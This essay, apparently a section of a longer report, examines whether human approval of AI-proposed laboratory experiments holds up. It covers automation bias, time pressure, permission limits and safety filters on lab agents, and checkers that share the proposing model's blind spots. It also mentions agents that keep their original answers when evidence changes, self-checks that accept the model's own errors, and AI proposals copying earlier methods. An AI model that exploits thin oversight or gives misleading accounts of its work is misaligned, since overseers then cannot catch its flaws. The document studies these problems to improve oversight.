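An AI system proposing an experiment can draw on much more information than a colleague from a neighbouring field. At Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, researchers gave an AI system the genome of brewer's yeast, information on its metabolism, and previous studies, and had it choose experiments. Wik (2026), in *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries*, quotes one of the researchers, Ievgeniia Tiukova, calling this "too much information for a human to analyse." A reviewer could check the procedure for one of those experiments, but would struggle to judge whether it was the right experiment to choose.

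Mitchell and colleagues report that experts rely on AI too much when a task is slightly outside their expertise, such as an experienced programmer working in an unfamiliar language. A laboratory equivalent might be a protein chemist who reviews a plan that depends on the behaviour of an unusual enzyme, and who understands enough to feel comfortable signing it without knowing enough to object.

Reviewers' expertise may also shrink. This part of the argument goes back to *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper on industrial control, which argued that automation can expand the problems with human operators instead of eliminating them. The machine takes over the routine work that kept operators' skills sharp and leaves them to handle the rare failures.

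Da Silva and colleagues expect the same in autonomous laboratories, especially among young scientists. Someone who has rarely used a pipette may not know how it feels when something is wrong, or when to distrust an automated result. DeBardeleben adds that scientists learn which odd results deserve a second look by working repeatedly with instruments, failed runs and imperfect data.

If training alongside robots does weaken reviewers' skills, the loss will take years to show. Most people who review AI-proposed experiments today learned to do experiments by hand, so their successes are weak evidence of how well a generation trained alongside the robots will review. Experiments can measure how quickly skills fade, and a later section covers them.

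### The authority of a good record

A reviewer at Ginkgo would have seen an average of one flawed plate in every 240. Naito notes that when errors are rare, reviewers check less and so miss a larger share of them.

A good record also encourages automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. Mitchell and colleagues describe users who treat fluent writing or citations as a sign of accuracy, and experienced programmers who assume that code is correct because it passes its tests. A laboratory reviewer could easily trust a proposed experiment because it passed a format check, but the Ginkgo plate that contained only glucose and ribose had passed one.

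Relying on a good record is partly sensible, because a reviewer with limited time should spend less of it on a system that rarely fails. But the record comes from earlier proposals and may be a poor guide when the system gets new ingredients, a new organism or a new goal. A reviewer who has approved 200 sound plates of one kind may know very little about the next kind.

Some evidence counts against this step of the argument. Da Silva and colleagues cite a survey by the publisher Wiley in which the share of researchers using AI rose from 45% in 2024 to 62% in 2025, while the share worried about AI systems making things up rose from 51% to 64%. So far, wider use has not made scientists more trusting. But the survey measured attitudes toward AI in research generally, and a researcher with this worry may still approve a plan without reading it after reviewing dozens of others that afternoon.

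### Refusing costs more than approving

The best measurements of what happens when reviewers must justify a refusal come from patents. A US patent examiner must grant an application unless the examiner can give grounds for rejecting it. Frakes and Wasserman (2014), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, studied 1.4 million applications decided between 2002 and 2012. They used the fact that examiners get less time per application as they are promoted. For applications about artificial intelligence, for example, the time allotted falls from 45.1 hours at a junior grade to 23.4 at a senior one.

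As their time fell by about half, the same patent examiners searched less for earlier inventions. They also rejected fewer applications for obviousness, which takes the most work because the examiner has to combine several earlier sources. The share of applications they granted rose by as much as 9 to 19 percentage points. The additional patents were probably weaker, since owners renewed them less often and later patents cited them less.

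Some promotions also free examiners from supervision, which could itself make them more lenient. But others change only the time allowed, and supervisors mostly assign applications at random, so the finding is fairly strong evidence that less time leads to more approvals. Patent examiners spend an average of 19 hours on an application, so the finding also suggests that laboratories should worry about time pressure even when reviewers aren't clicking through carelessly.

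A scientist can approve an AI-proposed experiment with a click, but refusing it may mean finding the flaw, explaining it to colleagues and perhaps leaving a robot idle. The reviewer often wants the result too. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that the person approving an action should not be someone who benefits from it.

But this imbalance depends on what happens to a proposal by default. When Molecule.one's chemists chose four proposals from a short list, they needed a reason to choose a proposal and could reject one by not choosing it. The problem is worst when a laboratory can run nearly everything its AI system proposes, because reviewers then need an argument to reject an experiment.

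Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop. If developers train a system on users' approvals, tired users will reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, and the system will produce more of them, making careful review even harder. This is a prediction, and laboratories can partly guard against it by training and judging systems on measured results. GPT-5, for example, received the protein yields from Ginkgo's plates, which a tired reviewer's approval could not raise.

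### The person who signed takes the blame

A laboratory might keep human approval even if it stopped catching flaws, because the reviewer could take the blame when an experiment goes wrong. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019), a study of high-profile accidents involving automated systems and the press coverage that followed, found that responsibility can fall on a person who had little control over what the machine did. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator," according to EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography.

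A reviewer who approves an experiment in twenty seconds still leaves a record that a named person approved it. The laboratory and the AI system's developer can point to that record after an accident, so both have a reason to keep requiring a signature even if the review doesn't stop any experiments.

The threat of blame does little to make reviewers careful when they have 128 plates to approve by the end of the day. This directly challenges the accountability argument for expert review, although that argument has some support. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. DeBardeleben proposes giving each consequential action a named owner within the institution, even when nobody chose the individual steps.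 That would put the blame closer to the people who decide how much time reviewers get.

### How fast autonomous laboratories are spreading

A weak approval process in a handful of laboratories would do limited harm, but companies, universities and governments are building more of them. Most of the examples below come from Scientific American, and the Swedish one comes from Wik.

| Laboratory or programme | Who runs it | Scale or status |
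|---|---|---|
| Recursion, Salt Lake City | Company | Up to 2.2 million experiments a week |
| Ginkgo's cloud laboratory, Boston | Company | Takes remote orders; a handful of new inquiries a day |
| Drug-discovery laboratory announced by Eli Lilly and Nvidia | Companies | Worth up to $1 billion over five years |
| A-Lab, Berkeley | University and national laboratory | About 100 times as fast as a human researcher |
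| Chalmers, Sweden | University | AI system proposes and interprets yeast experiments |
| Cattle microbiome project, Innovative Genomics Institute | Research institute | $1 million set-up with two specialists |
| Pacific Northwest National Laboratory | US government | $47 million Ginkgo system, opened in December 2025 |

The last of these belongs to the Genesis Mission, a US federal programme to use AI in science. Hundreds of millions of dollars in awards support the programme, and some of them would fund connecting advanced AI models with automated facilities and data at the national laboratories.

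These figures describe capacity, and people still choose many of the experiments, but the figures give an idea of how much work it would take to approve every one. Recursion uses plates with 1,536 wells. If each well counts as one experiment, 2.2 million experiments a week would fill about 1,430 plates, and spending half an hour on each plate would require 18 full-time reviewers. The cattle project has one automation engineer and one microbiologist, and reviewing experiments is presumably only part of their work.

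Computing research may be further along because it needs no robots. DeBardeleben cites OpenAI's figures for August 2026, when the company's research organisation used about three eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Experiments per active researcher were also at a record high. Tools for reviewers get less attention. *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (2026), which presents software for inspecting large collections of AI-generated research, notes that most work in the field goes into improving the agents.

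### Does competition shorten review?

There is pressure to move quickly. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory director Michael Witherell told Scientific American that "we need to go faster than China." Da Silva and colleagues argue that governments have promoted AI in science much faster than they have written rules for it. China's interim rules on generative AI, for instance, exclude scientific research. But none of this shows that reviewers spend less time on each experiment, and no autonomous laboratory seems to have published data on changes in its review times.

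The closest evidence is about code. Bodkin and colleagues examined changes to open-source AI projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code, between early 2024 and mid-2026. Their main comparison excluded accounts that submit changes in bulk. For changes with no detectable AI use, the share that another person formally reviewed stayed at about 80%, but reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of the early 2024 rate. A manager who checked only whether reviews took place would have largely missed this decline. For changes with signs of AI use, comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of the early 2024 rate.

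Over the same period, the typical regular contributor's code output nearly tripled, rising by 183%. Since comments per line roughly halved, reviewers may have written more comments in total than before. This calculation is rough because the two figures cover slightly different groups, but it fits Naito's picture of a fixed supply of attention spread over more material better than it fits the idea that reviewers have become careless.

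Fewer comments could also mean that the code had improved, or that software was catching the simpler problems. Bodkin and colleagues didn't count the faults that reviewers missed, or compare projects under more and less competitive pressure. So their data show lighter review where output grew, but not that competition caused it or that more errors got through as a result. Some researchers say they have mostly stopped reading code closely. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

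### A prediction from other fields

The main objection to this case is that its evidence comes from patents, software and industrial control, while few laboratories have published failures of approval. At Ginkgo, apparently nobody approved individual plates, so there was no approval process that could become a formality. The dispute over the A-Lab concerned what its scientists claimed after the experiments. At Molecule.one, reviewers caught a problem with a solvent. None of these projects followed the same reviewers for long enough to see whether their reviewing got worse.

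People who expect review to decay can answer that such failures would be hard to see. A badly designed experiment that a reviewer approved usually looks like any other experiment that did not work, and scientists rarely publish those. The approval rate doesn't show whether review was careful or perfunctory either, so a laboratory could have this problem for years without knowing. The lack of reported failures is therefore not reassuring, but it isn't evidence of decay either. People who say the failures are hidden need some other test that could prove them wrong. The obvious one is to measure whether reviewers stop a smaller share of flawed proposals after a year than they did at the start.

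Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt to AI agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to approve an action in a plan that is already running. The difference is smaller when a laboratory submits a complete plan and waits for an answer. They partly accept another objection, that better tools will solve the problem, but warn that an AI system's explanation of its own plan can be wrong and still make the user more confident in it.

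When experiments are slow or expensive, reviewers have few plans to read and good reason to read them. When experiments are cheap and safe, a laboratory can skip approval and accept an occasional spoiled plate. The prediction that review will become a formality is most convincing between these extremes, where a rule requires someone to sign every plan but nobody has set aside the hours to read them.

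## The case for automated checks in place of approval one by one

Some people think laboratories should adopt supervision by exception as a deliberate policy instead of asking reviewers to read every plan. People would set an experiment's goals and limits once, software would check each proposal against those limits, and people would handle whatever falls outside them.

Le Cong, a Stanford professor who co-founded the AI ventures LabOS and MedOS, compares letting AI run experiments to using a driverless car. Cong told Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News that he would "elevate humans to setting destinations". Scientists would set objectives and constraints, govern risks and interpret results, while AI carried out the work. He cites an insurance institute's figure that autonomous vehicles crash 68% less often per mile than human drivers. The comparison is less reassuring about the choice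 of experiment, because an experiment can run perfectly and still answer the wrong question, which is harder to notice than a crash.

Cong supports only part of this position. He thinks a fully self-driving laboratory is a bad idea and wants a person to approve any action the protocol does not explicitly include. He suggests writing that rule into the AI system's instructions, which is a weak safeguard if the system can ignore them.

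In Singapore in 2026, more than 100 researchers, developers and officials contributed to an international consensus on AI safety that takes a similar view of AI agents in general. It holds that people cannot approve every action once agents carry out long chains of actions. It recommends that people instead make decisions at chosen points, based on an action's risk and reversibility, and relax approval requirements as an agent proves reliable.

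### A laboratory agent that works inside limits

Builders of bounded laboratory agents put the limits in separate software that the agent cannot bypass. Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) describe one such agent, from chemist Alán Aspuru-Guzik's group at the University of Toronto, in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*. They tested it on a reaction that joins pairs of p-toluidine molecules into an azo compound, a type of molecule used in dyes.

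The agent proposed a plate of 28 wells, with six oxidant systems at four strengths each, plus four controls. Chemists reviewed the design and prepared the plate by hand. The agent then chose a well to measure, interpreted the result and chose the next well. The measurements came from an instrument that separates the chemicals in a sample and identifies them by mass.

Authorization worked as follows:

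1. The researcher described what the campaign required, and the agent drafted limits: the objective, the measure of success, the instrument method, the sample volume, the number of measurements and the permitted wells.
2. The researcher approved those limits once, on a card in the software.
3. The researcher separately switched on the agent's permission to act.
4. For each measurement, software checked that the permission was on, that the request fitted the approved limits, that the sample existed, and that the instrument was available and would use an approved method.
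5. The researcher could withdraw permission or press an emergency stop at any time.

The agent needed no further approval within those limits. Its longest stretch without a message from the researcher lasted almost eight and a half hours, during which it submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results. If each measurement had needed approval, someone would have had to stay at a screen for that whole time.

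The agent made 465 calls to its software tools during the campaign, including calls that only read or analysed data. The checks refused or deferred 12 requests.

| Reason | Requests |
|---|---|
| The agent repeated an identical call | 3 |
| The well was already in the queue | 3 |
| The campaign already existed | 2 |
| Another session was using the instrument | 2 |
| The researcher had not yet switched on permission | 1 |
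| The instrument's queue was full | 1 |

Most of these checks are traffic rules, and none assesses the quality of the science. Liu and colleagues say that the checks also don't assess whether an experiment is hazardous, and suggest adding a separate chemical-safety agent. During the campaign, the agent never tried to use an unapproved method or exceed its number of measurements, and nobody used the emergency stop. The campaign therefore provides little evidence of how well the limits would hold against an agent that tried to break them.

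One limit did change outside the approval process. About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher asked for every well to be measured and raised the maximum from 20 measurements to 30. The software had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the change went directly into the campaign's record. The campaign used exactly 20 measurements. The change was harmless and the researcher wanted it, but a laboratory that relies on limits has to control who can edit them.

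### How well the agent chose

Potassium permanganate at the highest strength gave the most product, and no other oxidant produced a tenth as much. Three organic chemists agreed with the agent's identification of the product, and the group later confirmed it against a sample they had made separately. The agent also flagged two wells in which the sample transfer had probably failed.

Because the researcher had asked for every well to be measured, this campaign could not show whether the agent was good at choosing which to measure. Liu and colleagues therefore ran 23 simulated campaigns with the stored data, in which the agent saw a well's result only after selecting it. With one or two measurements, it never identified the best well. With four, it did so in two campaigns out of three, and with eight or more, it always did. It typically found the best well at about the seventh measurement, compared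 with an average of 14.5 for a random order. At 15 minutes per measurement, that would save nearly two hours.

Random order is an easy standard to beat, though. A chemist who first measured the weakest dose of all six oxidant systems would have seen permanganate give more than five times the product of any other. Measuring its three remaining doses would then have found the best well by the ninth measurement at the latest. Starting with the strongest doses would have found it within six measurements. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that fixed schedules and standard optimisation software might also benefit from the plate's layout, but they did not compare the agent with either. They showed that the agent can choose sensibly on one plate, but not that it chooses better than a simple rule.

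The limits also affected how the agent searched. When it was allowed enough measurements to cover all 28 wells, it worked through the plate in order and did not reach the best well until the 21st. This was a single simulated campaign, so it may not be typical, but it suggests that setting generous limits to avoid interruptions could slow the search.

### Safety boundaries for more dangerous equipment

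A poor choice by the Toronto agent wasted a few minutes of instrument time. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a paper from Chinese universities and research institutes, proposes safeguards for laboratories where AI systems also control heaters, robot arms and reactive chemicals.

People first define the conditions under which the laboratory may operate, such as maximum temperatures, compatible chemicals and areas that a robot arm must avoid. The paper borrows this idea from automated driving. A filter called a control barrier function then enforces some of these limits while the equipment runs. It uses a quantity $h$ that is positive when the laboratory is safe and reaches zero at the boundary. For a reactor that must stay below a temperature $T_{\max}$, $h$ could be $T_{\max} - T$. A common version of the filter requires

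$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\gamma h,$$

where $\gamma$ is a positive constant that determines how quickly the system may approach the boundary. For the reactor, this means the temperature may rise no faster than $\gamma(T_{\max} - T)$. With a limit of 80°C and $\gamma$ set at 0.1 per minute (both invented), the reactor could warm by 2°C a minute at 60°C, by 0.2°C a minute at 78°C, and not at all at 80°C. If the AI system asks for more heat than that, the filter substitutes the closest command that obeys the rule.

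Each operation also follows a fixed procedure. The AI system submits a request, and the software reserves the equipment and records its current state. The software then simulates the whole operation on a digital copy of the laboratory and tests the simulation against the limits. The machines run the operation only if it passes, and sensors then confirm the result. A failed test or a large departure from the simulation stops the operation.

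In the main example in *Safe-SDL*, an AI system plans to add a catalyst all at once. The simulation predicts a dangerous jump in temperature to 300°C, so the software rejects the plan. The AI system then proposes adding the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes, and the software accepts the new plan. *Safe-SDL* calls this a documented intervention but does not name the reaction or the laboratory.

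Most of the framework remains a proposal. Its validation section draws on tests in which language models failed to recognise laboratory hazards, and on other groups' systems that use some of the same ideas. The tests are a good reason to want safeguards, but they do not measure how many dangerous plans these safeguards would stop. The filter's mathematics is sound, but its guarantee applies to a real reactor only if the reactor model is accurate and the sensors measure the right things. *Safe-SDL* recommends more cautious limits for novel reactions because their heat release is harder to predict. Automated checks are therefore least informative about the newest experiments, which are often the ones scientists most want to run.

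The paper also proposes giving a laboratory more autonomy after a long run without incidents, typically hundreds of operations. This requirement is less demanding than it sounds, because a laboratory where 1% of operations caused an incident would still have about a 5% chance of completing 300 in a row without one. That incident rate might be acceptable for spilled buffer but not for an escaped pathogen.

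### Can software judge the science?

Neither design judges whether an experiment is worth running. A laboratory that wanted software to judge this would probably use a language model as a reviewer. The best evidence on how well such reviewers work comes from reviews of finished papers. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Some of the criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers, and the others came from three AI models that could also read the papers' code and supplementary files.

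| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Significance of correct criticisms (0 to 2) | Correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human for each paper | 92.3% | 1.39 | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human for each paper | 79.1% | 1.30 | 36.2% |

The AI reviewers made more significant points than the top-rated human reviewer but were wrong more often. On the combined measure in the last column, GPT-5.2 did better than that reviewer, and the other two models did not differ significantly from them. Newer models have since replaced all three and may well do better.

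According to the scientists' comments, the AI reviewers' most common weakness was not knowing what a field considers normal. One criticised a particle physics paper for not publishing enough detail to reproduce its analysis, although physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, normally keep that material within their collaboration. The AI reviewers also said that information was missing when it was in the paper. One said an air pollution paper had not corrected a known bias, although the paper included an equation and several lines of text on the correction.

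AI reviewers were better at laborious checks, such as examining statistics and reading code. One scientist was impressed that an AI reviewer had compared a paper's equations with its code, and admitted to not doing this regularly because it takes too long. In an autonomous laboratory, such checks might catch errors like the unit conversion mistake that spoiled a plate at Ginkgo.

After reviewers list their criticisms, a person or another piece of software still has to decide which ones matter enough to stop an experiment. The AI reviewers made about four criticisms per paper. If each has an 86% chance of being correct, independently of the others, 45% of reviews will contain at least one mistake. A laboratory that stopped an experiment after any criticism would have a high false alarm rate. Human reviewers would cause the same problem, since a review with nine criticisms at 92% accuracy has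 about a one in two chance of containing a mistake.

The study also could not measure a hit rate, because nobody had a complete list of each paper's flaws. One AI reviewer raised about 27% of the points that a given human reviewer made, and a second human raised about 26%. People who want software to replace human reviewers can fairly say that human reviewers miss most of one another's points too. But these were finished papers with results to examine, and a reviewer of a proposed experiment has only the plan. (Software does not get tired, and a later section covers Anthropic's comparison of people with an automatic classifier.)

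### When the checker makes the same mistakes

A second check helps most when it catches the flawed proposals that the first one misses. If two checks each stop 80% of flawed proposals and their mistakes are independent, only 4% get past both. If they miss the same proposals, 20% get through, as they would with one check.

A checker built on the same language model as the proposer has the same gaps in its training. If the model wrongly believes that a solvent is harmless in a certain reaction, it may propose the solvent and then approve it. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested for this effect by asking six small, openly available models to answer questions about medical images and then check answers. On average, models checking their own work accepted 71% of the wrong answers. When every model also judged the others' wrong answers, without knowing which model had written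 them, all six were more likely to accept their own, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times as high. If a model had a 50% chance of accepting another model's error, those ratios would mean a 70% to 90% chance of accepting its own.

Hiding the model's original answer and asking it to solve the problem again did not reliably catch errors, because it made the same or a compatible error in 79% of cases. Jin and colleagues got better results with a more specific check. They had the model identify a visible feature that would distinguish its answer from an alternative, then look for that feature without seeing either answer. This cut the share of wrong answers it accepted by 14.6 percentage points compared with the best alternative method. The laboratory equivalent might be to ask a checker whether a particular solvent reacts with a particular oxidant, rather than whether the plan looks sound.

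Using a different company's model helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they share a developer or underlying design, and also if they are individually accurate. In the study by Kim and colleagues, when criticisms from two AI reviewers of the same paper were paired, 21% of the pairs made the same point, against 3% for two people. These figures somewhat exaggerate the difference, because the AI reviewers wrote shorter lists, so a shared point made up a larger fraction of the possible pairs.

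In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) found a similar lack of variety in proposals. They asked 12 models from four providers to suggest hypotheses extending published papers. For the materials science papers, ten hypotheses from one model amounted to about 2.9 distinct ideas, and ten from ten different models to only 3.6. They argue that adding an AI critic mostly reorders ideas that the underlying model was already likely to produce.

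Better models may also make errors that are harder to catch. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that weak models often contradict themselves, which gives a checker an easy reason to reject their answers. Strong models tend to build consistently on an early mistake, so their wrong answers are still coherent.

However, training can make models better at checking. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), even small models became much better at detecting errors in their own solutions after practising verification, and they could also check other models' solutions. This counts against the claim that a model can never check itself. This training may be harder to apply to proposed experiments, because it needs examples with known verdicts and nobody has a large collection of proposals reliably labelled as worth running or pointless.

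### Experiments that pass every check

The main objection to automated limits is that they catch known hazards and impossible plans but not pointless or confounded experiments. Suppose an AI system tests a new additive, and every well with the additive also gets a fresh batch of cell extract. The plan passes the checks because the volumes are allowed, the ingredients are in stock and the temperature is safe. But the experiment is confounded because the additive and the extract change together, so if the yield rises, nobody can tell which was responsible.

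*Safe-SDL* describes an actual failure that its safety limits would probably not have prevented. An AI-directed synthesis made the intended product along with an unexpected by-product of the same mass. The instrument could not tell them apart, so the system continued to the next steps and produced a complex mixture. The remedy was to add a second kind of measurement, which an experienced chemist might have asked for when reviewing the plan.

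Supporters of automated checks can reply that cheap, reversible experiments should be allowed to fail. At Ginkgo, for instance, reviewing every plate would have taken a lot of time and saved perhaps two plates. With automated checks, people would spend that time on goals, limits and surprising results.

This reply is strongest where tests are fast and materials are plentiful, but much of science doesn't meet those conditions. Google DeepMind points out that many researchers already struggle to get time in experimental facilities, and that automation cannot make cells grow faster. A pointless experiment that occupies a shared instrument for a month delays a useful one.

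Letting experiments fail also works only if someone notices the failure. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) tested AI agents on scientific data after removing or reversing the evidence for the expected answer. The agents often noticed the change but gave the original answer anyway. When the evidence was removed, agents built on Claude models still earned 77% of the benchmark's credit. Bisht and colleagues cite an evaluation of more than 25,000 AI agent runs, in which the agents ignored evidence in 68% of the records and revised a belief after contrary evidence in only 26%.

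The Toronto agent recognised failed measurements, but in the simulated campaigns its instructions were to treat any measurement below a numerical threshold as invalid and retry once. People can write a rule like that for a failure they expect. A confounded experiment may produce a strong, clean signal that triggers no rule, and the AI system could waste its next 50 experiments by designing them around that signal.

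## Can experts tell a good proposal from a bad one before it is run?

Automated checks can pass a confounded or pointless experiment, so a person has to catch it by reading the plan. That may be difficult. Joy Jiao told Scientific American that experiment designs are hard to verify. Ginkgo's glowing protein made results easy to check, but not the plans behind them. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a guide to AI research tools, explains more generally that ideas are hard to judge because their value depends on experiments nobody has run yet.

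The direct way to test reviewers is to have them score proposals, then run the proposals and compare the scores with the results. This is slow and expensive, but a group at Stanford University has done it for AI proposals in two linked studies of computing research.

### What reviewers thought on paper

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) paid 49 researchers to write one idea each for the first study, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* The researchers worked in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language. Every idea was a new way of prompting a language model, meaning wording and ordering its instructions, and addressed one of seven topics, such as bias or coding.

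An AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, produced 4,000 ideas on each topic. About 200 per topic remained after software removed near-duplicates, and the model ranked those by comparing them in pairs. Si also ranked the agent's ideas by hand, which gave a third set. A language model then rewrote all the ideas in one style, and in a small test people identified the AI ideas no better than chance. 79 researchers wrote 298 reviews without knowing where the ideas came from, spending about half an hour on each review.

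| Average score (1 to 10) | Human ideas | AI ideas, ranked by AI | AI ideas, ranked by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

The difference in novelty held up in three statistical tests, while the differences in feasibility were small enough to be due to chance. The comparison was somewhat uneven. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) points out that the AI ideas came from a very large pool, while each person contributed one. The human writers also did not submit their best ideas. Most thought of theirs on the spot, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of their past ideas.

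Reviewers' overall scores closely followed their scores for excitement (a correlation of 0.85, where 1 is a perfect match) and novelty (0.73), but were almost unrelated to their scores for feasibility (0.10). A laboratory with reviewers like these would tend to approve exciting experiments whether or not they were likely to work.

Reviewers also disagreed about which ideas were good. Si and colleagues randomly split each idea's reviewers into two groups, used one group's scores to pick out the best and worst quarters of the ideas, and checked how often the other group sorted those ideas the same way. The groups agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. On the same measure, reviewers of finished papers at two large AI conferences agreed more often, 66.0% of the time at NeurIPS 2021 and 71.9% of the time on papers about language models at ICLR 2024. So experts often disagree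 about ordinary human research too, but they seem to disagree more when they have no results to look at. Part of the difference is probably because most ideas had only two or three reviewers.

Agreement this low limits how accurate the reviewers can have been. Suppose half the proposals are good and half are bad, and two reviewers each classify a proposal correctly with probability $a$, making their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

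$$a^2 + (1-a)^2.$$

For two reviewers to agree 56.1% of the time, each reviewer's accuracy $a$ would be about 67%. For 71.9% agreement, it would be about 83%. The real accuracy is lower if reviewers tend to make the same mistakes, because two people who fall for the same appealing proposal agree without being right.

### What happened when people carried the ideas out

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, had 43 researchers carry out 43 ideas from the first study, 24 from AI and 19 from people. Each researcher received a random idea from topics they had chosen, had three months to complete it, and spent 103 hours on average. They could change experimental details but not the central method. Then 58 reviewers, again without knowing which ideas came from AI, wrote 181 reviews of the resulting papers and code.

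| Average score (1 to 10) | Human ideas: before → after | Change | AI ideas: before → after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | −0.01 | 5.78 → 4.73 | −1.05 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | +0.08 | 5.65 → 3.90 | −1.76 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | −0.05 | 6.00 → 4.13 | −1.88 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | −0.63 | 5.38 → 3.41 | −1.98 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly further on all four measures, which suggests that the first reviewers had overrated those ideas on paper. Poor execution is unlikely to explain the larger drop, because the second set of reviewers gave both groups the same average score for code quality and almost the same score for faithfulness to the original idea. However, people spent fewer hours on the AI ideas (94 on average, against 113).

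The evidence that the human ideas were better in the end is much weaker. They scored 0.56 points higher overall, but the 43 ideas varied widely in quality, and if each idea counts once, by its average score, a gap that size could easily be chance. The gap becomes statistically significant if all 181 reviews count as independent evidence, but four or five reviews of the same paper are not really independent.

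The difference between the two falls is significant mainly because it combines two gaps, the AI ideas' lead beforehand (0.79 points) and their deficit afterward (0.56), for a total of 1.35 points. Si and colleagues argue that comparing each idea with itself removes the differences in quality between ideas, but that can't be the main reason, because an idea's first score hardly predicted its second. The solid finding is that the lead the AI ideas had as proposals disappeared once they were run.

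Luck probably also exaggerated the fall. The 24 AI ideas that people carried out had an average effectiveness score of 6.00 as proposals, compared with about 5.5 for all the AI ideas in the first study. The 19 human ideas that were carried out had scored slightly below the average for all human ideas. New reviewers would probably have scored both groups closer to those averages even without seeing any results. Measured from the averages for the full sets, effectiveness fell by about 1.4 points for AI ideas and 0.3 for human ones, which is still a large difference.

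Overall scores before and after the ideas were run were only weakly related, for human ideas as well as AI ones. The correlation was −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ones. The human ideas kept most of their average score, but reviewers had little success predicting which would turn out well. With so few ideas, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.48 to 0.32 for AI ideas and from −0.32 to 0.57 for human ones, so the experts may have had some skill that the study was too small to detect.

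### What they overlooked

Reviewers missed some things that were impossible to see in advance. Many first-round reviewers assumed an idea would work when they judged it, and one wrote that the outcome was "pretty hard to predict". Almost all reviewers who saw results discussed how well the method performed.

But they also began to notice weaknesses that a careful reader could have found in the plan, such as missing comparisons with established methods or high computing costs. People carrying out the AI ideas found others. One plan called for a dataset that does not exist, and another relied on two that lacked the information its method needed. Several AI plans involved recruiting experts or native speakers to judge large numbers of answers, which was unrealistic in the time available. A first-round reviewer had praised one of these plans for its "analysis with real native speakers". The researchers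 replaced such judging with automatic scoring in six AI projects and no human ones, though leaving those six out did not change the main result.

The reviewers missed copying as well. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to assume that 50 AI-written research documents were plagiarised and to look for the sources. The documents were 36 new proposals from a smaller version of the Stanford agent, four examples that the Stanford group had published, and ten papers by another AI system. The experts judged that 18 (36%) copied a method outright or borrowed a large part of it without credit. The original papers' authors confirmed 12 of those cases (24% of the 50).

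Two of the four Stanford examples were among the confirmed cases. One of them proposed a method for measuring how uncertain a language model is. The method matched one in a 2023 paper step by step but used different names, such as "resonance graph" for the original's weighted adjacency matrix. The proposal had passed an automatic check for similar papers, and the Stanford reviewers had not flagged it.

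Those reviewers did consider earlier work, and 80 of their 298 reviews linked to existing papers to explain why an idea was not new. But they had been given a different task. Gupta and Pruthi's tests of software suggest that finding the source is the hard part. Two language models detected the copying about 89% of the time when given a copied proposal and its source side by side, but 51% and 69% of the time when they had to search for the source first.

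People who expect plagiarism may also overestimate it. In four cases, the original authors lowered an expert's similarity score by at least two points out of five. The study also had no human-written proposals for comparison, so it cannot show whether AI copies more than people do. A copied laboratory experiment could be safe and well designed and still waste a week reproducing a published result.

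### Newer proposals, but no newer test

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is very old by this field's standards, and current models may write better proposals. Nobody appears to have repeated the before-and-after comparison with them. The closest recent work only scores proposals on paper, without running them.

In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026), four human reviewers gave AI-written and expert-written proposals nearly the same average score, about 3.5, though they often disagreed with one another. AI reviewers scored the AI-written proposals much higher than the expert-written ones. Claude Opus 4.8 gave them average scores of 4.47 and 3.59, respectively, and ChatGPT Pro 5.5 gave them 4.41 and 3.47. This is a reason to be cautious about replacing human reviewers of proposals with models, even though scientists in the study by Kim and colleagues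 thought GPT-5.2 matched or beat the top-rated human reviewer on nearly half of finished papers.

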